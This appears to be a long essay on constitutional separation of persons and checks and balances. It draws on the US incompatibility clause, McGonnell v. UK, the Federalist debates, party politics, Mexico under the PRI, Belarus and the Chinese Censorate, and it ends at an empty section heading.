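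The framers wrote the clause mainly because they were worried about corruption. Royal governors in the colonies had bought support with paid offices, much as Walpole did in the Commons, and after independence every state constitution except those of New York and South Carolina strictly separated legislators from executive officials. New Jersey's stated aim was to keep its legislature free "from all suspicion of corruption". North Carolina barred anyone from holding more than one lucrative office of any kind. According to Calabresi and Larsen, only Virginia presented its ban as part of the separation of powers. Virginia barred anyone from exercising the powers of more than one branch at the same time, although county judges could sit in the assembly.

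### John Jay and John Marshall

Two early chief justices held executive office while on the Supreme Court. John Jay, the first chief justice, filled in as secretary of state for about six months in 1789–90. In 1794 President Washington sent him to London to negotiate a treaty, and Jay remained chief justice throughout. Senator Aaron Burr protested that such appointments exposed judges to executive influence. A judge who hopes for an embassy has a reason to please the president. The Senate still confirmed Jay by 18 votes to 8. Jay might also have had to interpret his own treaty in court, but he resigned as chief justice in 1795.

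The Senate confirmed John Marshall as chief justice on 27 January 1801, and he stayed on as secretary of state until 4 March. As secretary, he signed and sealed a commission making William Marbury a justice of the peace but, through an oversight, did not deliver it. Marbury sued for it, and in 1803 Marshall wrote the Court's opinion in the case, *Marbury v. Madison*.

An incompatibility rule would not have prevented this, although the episode seems to support one. The rule would only have made Marshall choose between his two offices in early 1801. He could have finished his work as secretary of state, joined the Court the next day and still heard Marbury's case two years later. Keeping him off the case would have required a recusal rule.

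Thomas Jefferson complained that the hope of executive posts had made judges "auxiliary to the Executive". After he became president in 1801, judges rarely received politically important posts, and the exceptions caused trouble. Justice Robert Jackson's work as a prosecutor at the Nuremberg trials in 1945–46 added to the Court's workload and infuriated Chief Justice Harlan Stone. Chief Justice Earl Warren cited the resulting bitterness when he at first refused to lead the inquiry into President Kennedy's assassination. Federal law still does not generally bar judges from executive posts, and in 1989 the Supreme Court allowed them to serve on the commission that writes sentencing guidelines. The states have been stricter, and by 1994, 46 of the 50 had constitutional provisions that largely kept judges out of executive office.

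The federal clause also allows one person to hold several executive posts. In September 2026 President Trump made Secretary of State Marco Rubio his permanent national security adviser. Martinez (2026), in *Marco Rubio Appointed as Trump's Permanent National Security Advisor*, reports that only Henry Kissinger had previously held both posts at once. Two months later Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief, took on the White House cyber office in addition to duties on AI. This was temporary while the nominee for the cyber post sought Senate confirmation, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*.

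Neither appointment breaches separation of persons, because all these posts belong to one branch. But the national security adviser helps the president weigh the State Department's advice against that of other departments, so Rubio now has to weigh his own department's advice. North Carolina's rule of 1776 would have covered such cases, and by 1994 at least 17 states had some ban on holding two posts within the executive branch.

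### Guernsey, Britain and France

A planning dispute on the Channel island of Guernsey led the European Court of Human Rights to consider whether a fair trial requires separate persons. The island's Bailiff was its senior judge, the president of its legislature and the head of its administration. In June 1990 Graham Dorey, then Deputy Bailiff, presided over the legislature when it adopted a development plan that reserved Richard McGonnell's land for glasshouses. McGonnell was living there in a converted packing shed. Five years later Dorey, by then Bailiff, presided over the court that rejected McGonnell's planning appeal.

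In *McGonnell v. the United Kingdom* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Guernsey had denied McGonnell an independent and impartial tribunal. Nobody alleged that Dorey was actually biased. The British government argued that he had only been an umpire in the legislature, but the court pointed out that he would have had the casting vote in a tie. The court found that because Dorey had presided when the legislature adopted the plan, McGonnell had legitimate grounds to doubt his impartiality in a case about departing from it.

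The court limited its judgment to that point and stated that the European Convention on Human Rights does not oblige countries to follow any constitutional theory. Sir John Laws, who sat as the British judge, added that despite the Bailiff's many roles, he would have found no violation if a different man had presided on each occasion. *McGonnell* therefore works like a recusal rule. Guernsey could have complied by finding another judge for the appeal and letting the Bailiff keep all his offices.

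Britain's Lord Chancellor held a similar range of offices. He sat in the cabinet, presided over the House of Lords and headed the judiciary. Masterman and Wheatle recall in *Unpacking Separation of Powers* that two legal scholars called him the "living refutation" of the separation of powers in England. Lord Irvine, Lord Chancellor in 2000, told Parliament two weeks after the Guernsey ruling that it did not affect his position (Hansard 2000).

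He was right on the narrow reading of the case, but Parliament went further. The Constitutional Reform Act 2005 ended the Lord Chancellor's role as a judge and made the Lord Chief Justice head of the judiciary in England and Wales. It also created a Supreme Court to replace the judges who sat in the House of Lords, and barred serving judges from taking part in that chamber's proceedings. The Lord Chancellor is still a minister and sits in Parliament.

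France's constitution of 1958 bars ministers from sitting in parliament, so a deputy who joins the government has to give up the seat to a substitute. Governments had fallen often in the previous decade, and the drafters thought deputies brought them down partly in the hope of becoming ministers in the next government. An amendment in 2008 weakened the rule as a deterrent by letting former ministers take their seats back.

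| | Legislator and minister | Legislator and judge | Minister and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 1776 | Banned | Banned, except for county judges | Banned |
| United States, federal | Banned | Banned | No ban, but now rare |
| France since 1958 | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Britain before the 2005 reform | Normal | Allowed for senior judges in the Lords | Combined in the Lord Chancellor |
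| Britain after the reform | Normal | Banned for senior judges | No longer combined in the Lord Chancellor |

### Four reasons for separate persons

A second officeholder usually brings another human body, other interests, another mind and another role. The arguments for separate persons do not all depend on the same one of these four differences.

The oldest argument is that nobody should judge their own case, which Sadler used against law-makers in 1649. It requires a judge with no stake in the outcome, so separate interests matter more than separate bodies or roles. A separate body is not enough, because a magistrate whose salary comes out of the fines has a reason to convict even if he has never worked for the ministry. A separate role is not enough either, because Marshall still had a stake in Marbury's case when he decided it, although he had left the State Department. *McGonnell* suggests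 that a stake need not involve money or power. Someone who helped to adopt a plan may be reluctant to admit that it has exceptions, so a fair hearing sometimes needs someone who has not already taken a position.

People also develop different loyalties and habits in different offices. Inspectors learn to look for offences, while magistrates learn to hear both sides. Alexander Hamilton warned that judges who worked often with the executive might come to share its political aims. If such habits carry over, the two offices need different people, unless a person can leave the habits behind when changing roles. Several Supreme Court justices accepted that judges could change roles in this way in *Hayburn's Case* (1792). They held that a court could not decide veterans' pension claims if the secretary of war could review its decisions, but thought that the same judges might decide the claims individually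 as commissioners.

Another difficulty with the argument from loyalty is that the hope of an office can influence people as much as holding one. Luther Martin, a delegate to the convention of 1787, complained that members of Congress could still sell their votes for a post and then resign to take it. He said the clause would drive away the flies "who were filled, to make room for those that were hungry", because the members' successors would be just as eager for posts. Martin wanted an ineligibility rule that would make members wait a year after leaving Congress before taking a federal office.

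One argument for banning people from holding two offices is that an official's request can be refused only by someone else. Suppose the minister of trade wants to close John Miller's bakery and needs a magistrate's order. If the minister is also the magistrate, nobody can turn him down. The magistrate must be someone who can reach a different conclusion and act on it. Different interests make a refusal more likely but are not essential, because two people who both want bakers to be honest can disagree about whether Miller broke the law. Separate people in separate roles do not guarantee independent judgment. A magistrate who always does as the minister asks does not check his power, and loyalty to a shared party can have much the same effect.

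Separate officeholders can also make it easier to assign blame precisely. A person who holds every office is easy to blame, since nobody else could be responsible, but when a baker pays an unjust fine, the fault may lie in the rule, the inspection or the judgment. Separate officeholders each have a reason to expose the others' mistakes. Finding the mistake requires only distinct roles with separate records, and one person can hold both roles, as when a judge who also passes sentence writes separate findings. To correct it, though, voters or superiors need to be able to remove a careless inspector without losing a good magistrate, and with human officials that requires two people.

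The other three arguments depend mainly on interests and minds, yet incompatibility rules require only separate bodies, because bodies are easy to count. Calabresi and Larsen observe that the American clause is so clear that even the cleverest politicians do not try to evade it, whereas a rule requiring "independent minds" would mean investigating every officeholder. Counting bodies is a reasonable substitute for that investigation as long as each new officeholder brings a separate mind, which is true of human beings but may not be true of copies of one AI model.

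### How much depends on separate personnel?

The American clause was meant to protect Congress from a president who might win over its members with jobs, but Calabresi and Larsen argue that it ended up protecting the president from Congress. Without it, they think, powerful senators and representatives would have demanded cabinet posts, the president would have had to agree, and the departments would have been run by people with their own voters and seats in Congress. They therefore believe that the clause "almost single handedly" kept parliamentary government out of the United States. Congress instead developed committees that shadow the departments, which Calabresi and Wexler's *Article I, Section 6* calls the "stunted growth" of a parliamentary system.

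Calabresi and Larsen also claim a ban on holding two offices always helps the weaker of the two institutions, because the stronger would otherwise use shared officeholders to control it. In eighteenth-century Britain the king handed out the offices, so a ban would have protected the Commons. Without the clause in America, they argue, Congress would have demanded the offices, so the ban protects the president. They wrote in 1994 and considered Congress the more powerful branch. If the presidency is now stronger, their principle implies that the clause protects Congress instead.

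Calabresi and Larsen see a long movement towards "one person, one office". By their count, 40 state constitutions had a general separation-of-powers clause, and 29 of these also barred one person from exercising the powers of two branches. But their history of the federal courts weakens the claim that the system depends on such rules. For two centuries no written rule barred judges from executive office, and disapproval of the practice was the main restraint. The occasional lapses damaged the Court's reputation but did not bring down the system. Calabresi and Larsen regard those lapses as a reason to write the ban into the Constitution.

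Other critics thought the United States had too much separation of this kind. Lloyd Cutler, a former White House counsel, led a campaign to repeal the clause so that members of Congress could serve in the cabinet. Calabresi and Larsen reply that ending divided government would not make the government more efficient, and that repeal would weaken the president. They also argue that cabinet members with seats in Congress would be torn between their local voters and the nation. Britain has ministers in its legislature and remains free, but it has no separately elected president, so it is an imperfect guide to the effects of repeal in the United States.

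The claim about parliamentary government is the weakest part of the argument. Calabresi and Larsen acknowledge that a British-style system was already impossible in the United States, because Congress does not normally choose the president. They say the clause instead ruled out the French mixture of an elected president and a cabinet answerable to parliament. But France has that mixture even though it also bans ministers from sitting in parliament. French ministers are answerable because the National Assembly can vote the government out of office. The US Congress can remove a cabinet secretary only by impeachment, and repealing the clause would not change that.

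## Checks and balances, and their conflict with pure separation

Impeachment gives a legislature the work of a court, and a veto gives a president a share in law-making. If the legislature votes to raise the minimum weight of a loaf from 800 to 900 grams and the president refuses to sign, the minimum stays at 800 grams.

A constitution therefore cannot have both a veto and strict separation of functions. Separation of persons does not conflict with the veto, because a president can refuse to sign bills without having a seat in the assembly.

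The Anti-Federalists, who opposed ratifying the US Constitution, made this mixing one of their main objections. Madison replied in three essays within eight days.

### Madison's defence of mixing

In *The Federalist 47*, published on 30 January 1788, Madison argued that the critics had misread Montesquieu. Montesquieu took England as his model of liberty, and in England the king could veto any law and appointed the judges, while the House of Lords heard final appeals. Madison inferred that Montesquieu objected only to the same hands holding the whole power of two branches, not to one branch having a "partial agency" in the acts of another. The English king passed this test because he could not make a law alone or try a case himself.

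Madison then found some mixing of powers in every state constitution he examined. Massachusetts banned each branch from exercising the others' powers, yet its governor had a limited veto and its senate tried impeachments. New Jersey's governor presided over one chamber of the legislature and sat on the highest court.

This is a fair reading of Montesquieu, whose chapter on England gives the monarch a veto, but it is a weak test for a constitution. If the ministry of trade tried every case except murder, it would not hold the whole judicial power, but it would still judge the bakers it accused. Madison conceded that some states had mixed the branches too much. Two days later, in *The Federalist 48*, he set a stricter standard, under which no branch may have an "overruling influence" over how another uses its powers.

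In that essay, Madison argued that written boundaries, which he called "parchment barriers", do not hold by themselves. His main evidence came from Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of Virginia. The state's constitution expressly separated the three branches, but the governor and judges depended on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for their jobs. When the legislature took over their work, they could not resist effectively, because it could pass its decisions as statutes that bound them. Madison concluded that branches stay separate only if they are partly mixed, so that each has some control over the others.

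Madison expected most encroachment to come from legislatures. Their powers were broad and hard to define, which let them hide an encroachment inside a complicated bill, and they controlled the money. Many people today worry more about presidents, but the argument against relying on written boundaries applies whichever branch is strongest.

*The Federalist 51* explains what should replace them. Officials need "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist. Suppose the assembly passes a bill that replaces the ministry's inspectors with its own. The minister of trade may care nothing for bakers, but he would lose staff and influence, so he urges the president to veto the bill. Madison wanted to use such self-interest, so he tied each official's ambition to the powers of his office.

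For the same reason, he wanted members of each branch to have as little say as possible in choosing members of the other branches or setting their pay. He accepted an exception for judges, because they need special qualifications and because a judge with permanent tenure soon stops feeling dependent on whoever appointed him. He also doubted that an absolute veto would work, since a president might lack the nerve to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. The Constitution instead lets two-thirds of each house override a veto.

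### The Anti-Federalist objection

The Anti-Federalists replied that mixing the branches hides who is responsible. *Checks, Not Balances*, a law review article that reconstructs the debate, quotes one who feared that the people would be "perplexed and divided" about the source of abuses, some blaming the Senate and others the House. Voters who cannot tell who is responsible do not know whom to vote out. In the bread case, the assembly might drop a clause protecting small bakers because the president has threatened a veto. When the bakers complain, the assembly can blame the president, who can point out that the assembly wrote the bill.

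Thomas Paine had made the same complaint in *Common Sense* (1776). Carrington recounts that Paine also thought it absurd for institutions to check one another, since each would have to be both supreme and subordinate. That charge is mistaken, because two bodies can each have the power to refuse without either being supreme.

Some Anti-Federalists also feared collusion. Madison expected branches with a share in each other's authority to resist one another, but these critics predicted that the branches would come to have the same interests and combine against the people.

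*Checks, Not Balances* draws on the work of the political theorist Bernard Manin, who stresses how much the Anti-Federalists wanted precision in a constitution. He also notes that they opposed the president's veto and the Senate's role in appointments but accepted a two-chamber legislature. Two chambers also make it harder to assign blame, but the Anti-Federalists accepted them because both exercise the same kind of power. Their objection to the veto therefore rested partly on separation of functions and not only on responsibility.

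The Constitution's defenders answered that nobody could define the three powers exactly, and that strict boundaries had not restrained the state legislatures. This is a good reply to the claim that strict separation would be safer, but it does not answer the complaint that shared powers make it hard to tell who is to blame. The Constitution reduces this problem for vetoes, because a president must return the bill with written objections and Congress must record how each member votes on an override. But if a threatened veto changes a bill before anyone votes, the public may never learn who was responsible.

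### Five devices

The main checks in the United States differ in who uses them, when, and with what effect.

| Device | Who acts | When | Effect | Conflict with strict separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | President | After both houses pass a bill | Blocks it unless two-thirds of each house override | Yes, the executive shares in legislation |
| Confirmation | Senate | Before an appointee takes office | Blocks the appointment | Yes, if appointing officials is an executive act, as Madison thought |
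| Control of money | Congress | Before the executive spends | Blocks the spending | No, because Congress acts by passing a law |
| Judicial review | Courts | Usually after a law takes effect, when someone sues | Blocks enforcement | Disputed |
| Impeachment | House accuses, Senate tries | After misconduct | Punishes by removal and sometimes a ban on future office | Yes, the legislature acts as a court |

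A strong positive check need not breach the pure doctrine. For example, the assembly can stop a ministry's raids on bakeries by refusing to fund them, which is a purely legislative act.

Judicial review is harder to classify, because a court that refuses to apply an unconstitutional law is deciding a case, but its decision can end the law for everyone. In the *Yale Law Journal*, Bowie and Renan dispute the common view that courts should enforce the boundary between Congress and the president. Under that view, judges can strike down an arrangement that both branches have accepted, based on the judges' own idea of what each branch's powers imply.

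Other checks can only delay decisions. Britain's House of Lords can hold up most bills for about a year, which gives opponents time to organise but leaves the final decision with the Commons. Delay is much more useful against a hasty law than against a determined majority.

A check that blocks an official's action can protect a baker before the action harms him. Impeachment comes after the harm, so it protects him only if the fear of it deters officials from harming him in the first place.

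### What a working check needs

A legislature can have all the powers in the table and never use them, as happens in some one-party states. A check works only if the person who holds it has five things:

- Information about what the other branch is doing. A president cannot sensibly veto an encroachment that lies hidden in a long bill about flour.
- Authority to stop or punish it. Virginia's judges could see that the legislature was deciding their cases, but they had no effective power to prevent it.
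- A motive to act. A minister who expects to gain from an unlawful raid will not report it.
- Independence from the branch being checked. A judge whose salary the legislature can cut has a reason to give way, and a checker who relies on the other branch's advisers, human or AI, may repeat their mistakes.
- Time to reach a decision. New York gave its Council of Revision, which consisted of the governor and senior judges, ten days to reject a bill or propose changes.

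These conditions can conflict. An official who works closely with a ministry knows more about it than an outsider does, but is also more likely to share its outlook. A long review period allows a careful decision, but without a deadline the reviewer could block a bill by never deciding. New York's deadline prevented that, and two-thirds of each house could override the council.

### Parties and the missing motive

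Madison expected officials to defend their branch's powers because their ambitions were tied to their offices. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that political parties had largely removed this motive. Suppose Anna Reed, the member of the assembly, belongs to the president's party, and the president claims one of the assembly's powers. If she resists, any benefit goes to the whole assembly, including her opponents and whoever next holds her seat. But she suffers the consequences herself, because she has quarrelled with the leader on whose popularity her re-election may depend. If the president belonged to the other party, the same quarrel might help her career.

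Levinson and Pildes therefore expected the rivalry between Congress and the president to depend on whether one party controls both (unified government) or different parties do (divided government). According to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, their article challenged the account of checks and balances that American children learn at school. The article found that unified government had been more common than divided government since 1832. If so, Madison's mechanism has been at its weakest for most of the time since then.

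The record of major confrontations fits the argument. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* lists the Watergate inquiry, the Church Committee's 1975 investigation of domestic spying and the Iran-Contra hearings, all conducted when Democrats controlled Congress and a Republican was president. The House impeached Andrew Johnson, Bill Clinton and, twice, Donald Trump, and each time the president's opponents controlled it. The political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran also found that Congress gives the executive less discretion under divided government.

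Other evidence is less favourable. David Mayhew, another political scientist, counted major investigations of the executive from 1946 to 1990 and found about as many under unified government as under divided government. Parties were looser for much of that period than they are now, so his result does not refute the claim that disciplined parties weaken checks. It suggests that the effect depends on how united the parties are, not just on which party holds each branch.

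The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Parties, not Powers?* (2021) calls the argument "somewhat overstated", because politicians can be loyal to both a party and an institution. For example, Democrats held about three-quarters of the Senate in 1937, but it still stopped President Roosevelt's plan to add justices to the Supreme Court. In 2021 seven Republican senators voted to convict Trump, but their institutional loyalty wasn't enough to make the check work, because the vote fell ten short of the required two-thirds. A companion post, *Separation of Powers?* (2021), treats it as a sign that the separation of powers is breaking down when members of Congress change their constitutional views whenever the presidency changes party.

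Even a Congress that wants to resist an overbearing executive may be unable to. Wald (2007), discussing an article by Senator Charles Schumer, describes a Congress whose way of working had decayed over decades until it could no longer act together against one.

Competition between parties supplies some of what a check needs. As Levy notes, an opposition party has the job of watching the government and telling voters what it finds. But under unified government the opposition usually lacks the authority to act on its motive to investigate, and the majority that has the authority lacks the motive. Divided government gives the opposition both. Levy thinks that even this doesn't make up for the loss, because the public sees the opposition's investigations as partisan attacks. A president's opponents may also pursue him for reasons that have little to do with whether he broke the law.

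Parliamentary systems have the same difficulty, since the government normally leads the majority in parliament. Members can remove a prime minister far more easily than Congress can remove a president, but Levy observes that a party is more likely to drop a leader for being unpopular than for being lawless. Coalitions can help, because a partner with its own voters has a reason to object. Voting systems that give parties seats in proportion to their votes make coalitions more common.

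Reform could address part of the problem. Ferejohn (2012) notes that Levinson and Pildes suggested ways to make checks more effective under unified government. One possibility is to give the opposition formal powers. In Germany, the Bundestag must set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members demand one, which gives the power to investigate to the members who have a motive to use it. They can then expose misconduct, although they still need a majority to pass a law or remove the government.

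Weaker checks also have defenders. In an exchange in the *Boston Review*, Miller argues that Americans made their greatest gains in health, economic security and democracy during periods of strong national authority. The New Deal of the 1930s and the Great Society programmes of the 1960s needed unified government, landslide victories and at least 57 per cent of seats in both chambers. On this view, checks mostly prevent majorities from getting reforms they have voted for. Huq replies that elected autocrats first weaken the courts and the legislature, and then skew elections so that the opposition has little chance of winning.

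Huq and Miller are describing the same property, because a veto blocks good and bad measures alike. Huq's point is stronger on takeovers, since a majority that loses a vote on pensions can try again but may have no fair election in which to reverse a takeover. Miller's point still counts against constitutions with many vetoes, because people who go without a pension in the meantime are also harmed.

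### Do checks replace separation?

*Checks, Not Balances* argues that the branches' power to check one another is the whole formal basis of separation under the US Constitution. On this view, courts do not need to define legislative power. An agency may write general rules if a properly enacted statute authorises it, and a branch breaches separation only when its actions would let it dominate another. This avoids most of the trouble with sorting acts into three functions.

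Checks alone do not give people the protection of separate functions, because every branch can consent to closing John Miller's bakery without any general rule. Levy adds that any large organisation has rival centres of power. In Nazi Germany, the SS, the Gestapo and the army competed and sometimes limited one another, but this did nothing to establish the rule of law.

Madison treated checks as a means of keeping the branches separate. In 1789 he presented Congress with an amendment declaring that each branch must keep to its own powers, and remarked that the best way to secure this in practice might be to provide checks against encroachment. Congress did not adopt the amendment. In a later debate over who should choose the routes of post roads, he granted that the exact boundary between legislative and executive power was hard to find, but objected to mixing the two until no boundary was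 left.

Checks replace one part of the pure doctrine, the rule that each branch must keep wholly to its own function. They cannot replace separation of persons, because a president who also controlled every vote in Congress would be vetoing only his own decisions. Whether checks need separate functions depends on their purpose. If the purpose is only to get a second opinion on every decision, two bread boards can hold vetoes over each other, whatever kind of power each uses. But Madison wanted officials to resist encroachment, and a minister cannot recognise an encroachment without some idea of which work belongs to his office. Otherwise he can only oppose the measures he dislikes, as an opposition party usually does.

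## Separate branches under one ruler, and checks under an undivided sovereign

Officials can know exactly which work belongs to their offices and still fail to defend it if the person encroaching on it controls their careers. Mexico had a separate congress and supreme court, but for some sixty years of the twentieth century they rarely blocked the president. Imperial China had no independent branches, since all authority belonged to the emperor, but it employed officials to accuse other officials and to tell the emperor when he was wrong.

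### Mexico under the PRI

Article 49 of the Mexican constitution of 1917 divides government into legislative, executive and judicial powers and forbids uniting any two of them in one person or body. Members of Congress needed their chamber's permission to take another paid government post, and had to stop acting as legislators while they held it. Congress could reject the president's bills, and from 1928 the Senate had to approve his Supreme Court nominees. On paper, Mexico therefore had separate functions, separate persons and positive checks.

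In 1929 Plutarco Elías Calles, a former president, founded the party that later became the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI). It held the presidency until 2000 and controlled both chambers of Congress until 1997. From the mid-1930s the serving president was also the party's real leader and made the final choice of its candidates, including his own successor.

| Office | Power on paper | Why its holder needed the president |
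|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | Reject bills and budgets | A ban on consecutive terms, adopted in 1933, meant that every member would soon need another job |
| State governor | Run a state independently of the national government | The party chose the candidates, and the Senate could declare that a state's government had ceased to exist and replace the governor |
| Supreme Court justice | Protect people from unlawful acts by officials | The president made the nominations, and some justices hoped for another political post |

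Suppose Anna Reed is a deputy in this system and the president sends Congress a bill that would put small bakeries out of business. Her voters hate it, but they cannot re-elect her when her three-year term ends. Her next post, perhaps in a ministry or a state government, depends on the party, so she votes for the bill. The ban on consecutive terms was meant to stop politicians from entrenching themselves, but it also removed legislators' main reason to please anyone except the party leadership.

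The sociologist Pablo González Casanova found that in 1935, 1937 and 1941 the deputies passed every one of the president's bills unanimously. Unanimous votes do not prove obedience, because a president can settle objections privately before sending a bill. But the political scientist Jeffrey Weldon noted that presidents were much weaker in the years after 1917, when Congress often resisted them under the same constitution. He traced their later dominance to four conditions: a presidential constitution, one party controlling both the presidency and Congress, discipline within that party, and the president's leadership of it. If any of these disappeared, he argued, the president would have only the powers written in the constitution.

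Later events support Weldon's explanation. The PRI lost its majority in the lower house in 1997 and the presidency in 2000. In 2002 the Senate refused to let President Vicente Fox travel to the United States and Canada, using a power that had long been a formality. The courts also became bolder, but this is weaker evidence because a 1994 reform had replaced the justices and given the Supreme Court new powers.

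The separate court had some value even at the height of PRI rule. Mexicans could bring a suit called an *amparo*, which asks a federal court to stop an official from violating the plaintiff's rights. Between 1917 and 1960, by González Casanova's count, plaintiffs won roughly a third of the suits that named the president among the officials responsible. Many of the plaintiffs were landowners and companies. A baker with a good lawyer and no political importance might well have won too. The separation of functions gave people some protection in cases that mattered little to the president, but a judge who wanted another post had reason to be careful in cases that mattered to him.

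The ban on re-election restrained Mexican presidents more reliably than any other rule. Every president from 1934 onwards left after one six-year term, and none came back. None of the three ideals requires a term limit, because it divides power between successive rulers rather than between branches. The ban also had many supporters, because every ambitious politician in the party stood to gain when the president left.

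### Belarus

Article 6 of Belarus's constitution divides state power among legislative, executive and judicial bodies and requires them to be independent and to check and balance one another. The constitution also bars members of parliament from serving as president or as judges. Alexander Lukashenko won the presidency in 1994 and took a seventh term in January 2025.

At first, the other branches resisted Lukashenko. In 1996 he called a referendum on amendments that would greatly increase his powers. The Constitutional Court held that the vote could only be advisory, and members of parliament began impeachment proceedings. He declared by decree that the result would be binding, won the vote and formed a new lower house from 110 members of the old parliament who supported him. Lukashenko had not chosen the members of the court or parliament that resisted him, and the resistance ended once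 he had changed who sat in them.

The dismissal of Mikhail Pastukhov, a judge on that court, shows how he did this. Parliament had elected Pastukhov in 1994 for eleven years. In January 1997 a presidential decree dismissed him on the ground that his term had expired. He sued, but the Belarusian courts refused to hear the case. The United Nations Human Rights Committee found in 2003 that Belarus had violated his rights, but he did not get his job back. Vile distinguishes the formal procedures of government from the "process" around them, which is all the activity that determines how people use those procedures. He warns that process can make a procedure do the reverse of what it was meant to do. In Pastukhov's case, the decree used a fixed term, which is meant to protect a judge from dismissal, as the excuse for dismissing him.

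After the 1996 referendum, the president appointed half of the Constitutional Court and most other judges. New judges serve for five years, after which the president decides whether to reappoint them. A magistrate in her fourth year might have to decide whether to close John Miller's bakery, which displayed an opposition flag. She and everyone who appears before her know that the president will decide on her reappointment, so nobody needs to tell her how to rule.

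Amendments adopted in 2022 gave constitutional status to the All-Belarusian People's Assembly, a body of up to 1,200 delegates that elects the judges of the two highest courts on the president's proposal. Its delegates include representatives of the legislature, the executive and the judiciary, and the amendments let the president chair it. Lukashenko became its chairman in April 2024. This arrangement openly breaches separation of persons, but he had gained control through appointments more than twenty-five years earlier, and the ban on holding two offices was no longer restraining anyone.

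Mexico and Belarus both show that separating persons does little if one person selects them all. Both countries had different people in different offices, as an incompatibility rule requires, but the officeholders' careers all depended on the president. In Mexico they depended on him through a party that also limited how long each president could stay, whereas in Belarus they depend on one man, who has had no such limit since a referendum removed it in 2004.

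### How common are sham constitutions?

The law professors David Law and Mila Versteeg tried to measure how often governments break their constitutional promises. They checked 729 constitutions from 188 countries, adopted between 1946 and 2010, for fifteen rights. The rights fell into three groups: personal integrity rights, such as freedom from torture; civil and political freedoms; and socioeconomic and group rights. Law and Versteeg then compared the promises with ratings of how governments behaved, most of which began in 1981.

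The score covers only the rights in a country's constitution. A government gets one point for each right it fully respects and a fraction of a point for each right it partially respects. The score is the total points divided by the number of rights in the constitution. A country that promises ten rights, fully respects four and half-respects two gets five points out of ten, or 0.5.

Law reported in *Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"* (I-CONnect, 2012) that Sudan scored worst, closely followed by Zimbabwe. Uganda was not among the worst twenty-five, although a constitutional lawyer in Kampala had just called its constitution "an elaborate farce". Law explained that the lowest scores go to countries that promise many rights and violate them, while countries that promise few do not score too badly, however they behave. A dictatorship that promised only two rights and respected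 both would score a perfect 1. The scores therefore measure how well a country keeps its constitutional promises, not how free it is. Versteeg told the University of Virginia that only 12.3 per cent of countries with a constitutional ban on torture, a common promise, fully uphold it.

Among dictatorships, monarchies and military regimes are more likely to write candid constitutions that limit or leave out basic rights, while civilian and party-based regimes more often promise rights they do not respect. This may be because a party that claims to rule in the people's name finds it harder to deny them rights in writing.

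These findings concern rights, so they are only indirect evidence about separated branches. A government can torture prisoners while keeping its legislature and courts independent of each other, at least for a time. Dybvig, in a University of Bergen thesis, noted that most measures of compliance deal with rights, and built an index for 175 states over 41 years that also covers rules about the executive, the legislature, and the judiciary and public administration. Data on 175 countries since 1900 suggest that governments comply more with constitutions under which a head of state or government can lose office for breaking the rules. This would fit the view that promises need a positive check behind them, but countries willing to adopt such a clause may have been more law-abiding to begin with.

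Evidence on the courts bears more directly on separation. Melton and Ginsburg (2014), in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, compared what constitutions provide for judges with how independent the judges are in practice. Earlier studies had disagreed, some finding a close match and others no relationship at all. Melton and Ginsburg looked at six kinds of protection:

- a statement that the courts are independent
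- appointment for life
- a selection procedure that no single politician controls
- a removal procedure that no single politician controls
- a short list of permitted grounds for removal
- a ban on cutting judges' salaries

Only the rules on selection and removal made judges more independent in practice, and they worked in combination. This makes sense because a president who controls only appointments can wait and appoint loyal judges, and one who controls only removal can threaten sitting judges with dismissal. Declaring independence, as Belarus's Article 6 does, had no detectable effect of its own.

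The effect was strongest in authoritarian regimes and where something else already checked the executive. The first finding is surprising, because dictators seem the least likely to obey a rule about judges. One possible explanation is that democratic courts have other protection, such as competing parties and a free press, so the written rules matter less there. The second finding may explain why good rules failed in Mexico. The president nominated justices and the Senate approved them, but the same party controlled both. A study that codes constitutional texts cannot detect this unless it also measures who holds the offices.

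### The Censorate's two tasks

A Chinese emperor could make a law, order its execution and decide any case under it. Under him worked the Censorate, which Hucker (1951), in *The Traditional Chinese Censorate and the New Peking Regime*, described as a feature of Chinese government for more than two thousand years. The English name comes from the censors of ancient Rome, though Hucker, who wrote the standard account of the institution under the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), considered the comparison misleading. The censors did not mainly suppress books. They had two tasks, which pointed in opposite directions:

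- **Impeachment.** Censors watched other officials and reported their misconduct to the emperor.
- **Remonstrance.** Censors told the emperor when his own conduct or policy was wrong.

In earlier dynasties, one office dealt with questions of law and another with questions of policy, according to Taiwan Review's *The Chinese Control Yuan in Historical Perspective* (1954). By Ming times the censors did both.

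Confucius endorsed remonstrance. When asked how to serve a ruler, he said that a minister should not deceive the ruler but should oppose him to his face. According to The Diplomat (2025), criticism counted as a form of loyalty because the ruler's authority was never final and depended on the mandate of Heaven. Emperors accepted this in principle, and many publicly invited criticism.

Impeachment served the emperor's own interests, because he lived in a palace and governed an enormous country through officials who had good reason to hide their failures. Hucker notes that censors were traditionally called the emperor's "ears and eyes". The Ming had about 110 investigating censors, who checked accounts, visited granaries and prisons, and made year-long inspection tours of the provinces. If a local magistrate extorted money from a baker, a touring censor might hear of it and report him.

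The emperor appointed the censors and could dismiss them. Most investigating censors were fairly young men of low rank, who had less to lose than a minister and more to gain from a reputation for courage. The first Ming emperor feared any subordinate who controlled a whole branch of the administration. In 1380 he abolished the Censorate's senior posts along with those of the central administration. He restored the Censorate's senior posts three years later, but each investigating censor still answered individually to the throne, so a chief could neither stop him from sending in a report nor protect him afterwards.

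The Censorate did not separate functions. Censors accused officials and also took part in reviewing serious criminal cases, so they worked as both prosecutors and judges. The separation of persons was incomplete too. From 1453 the officials who coordinated provincial government regularly received high censorial titles to make their work easier. They therefore had the prestige of the Censorate while running the administration that censors were supposed to inspect.

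### From accusation to verdict

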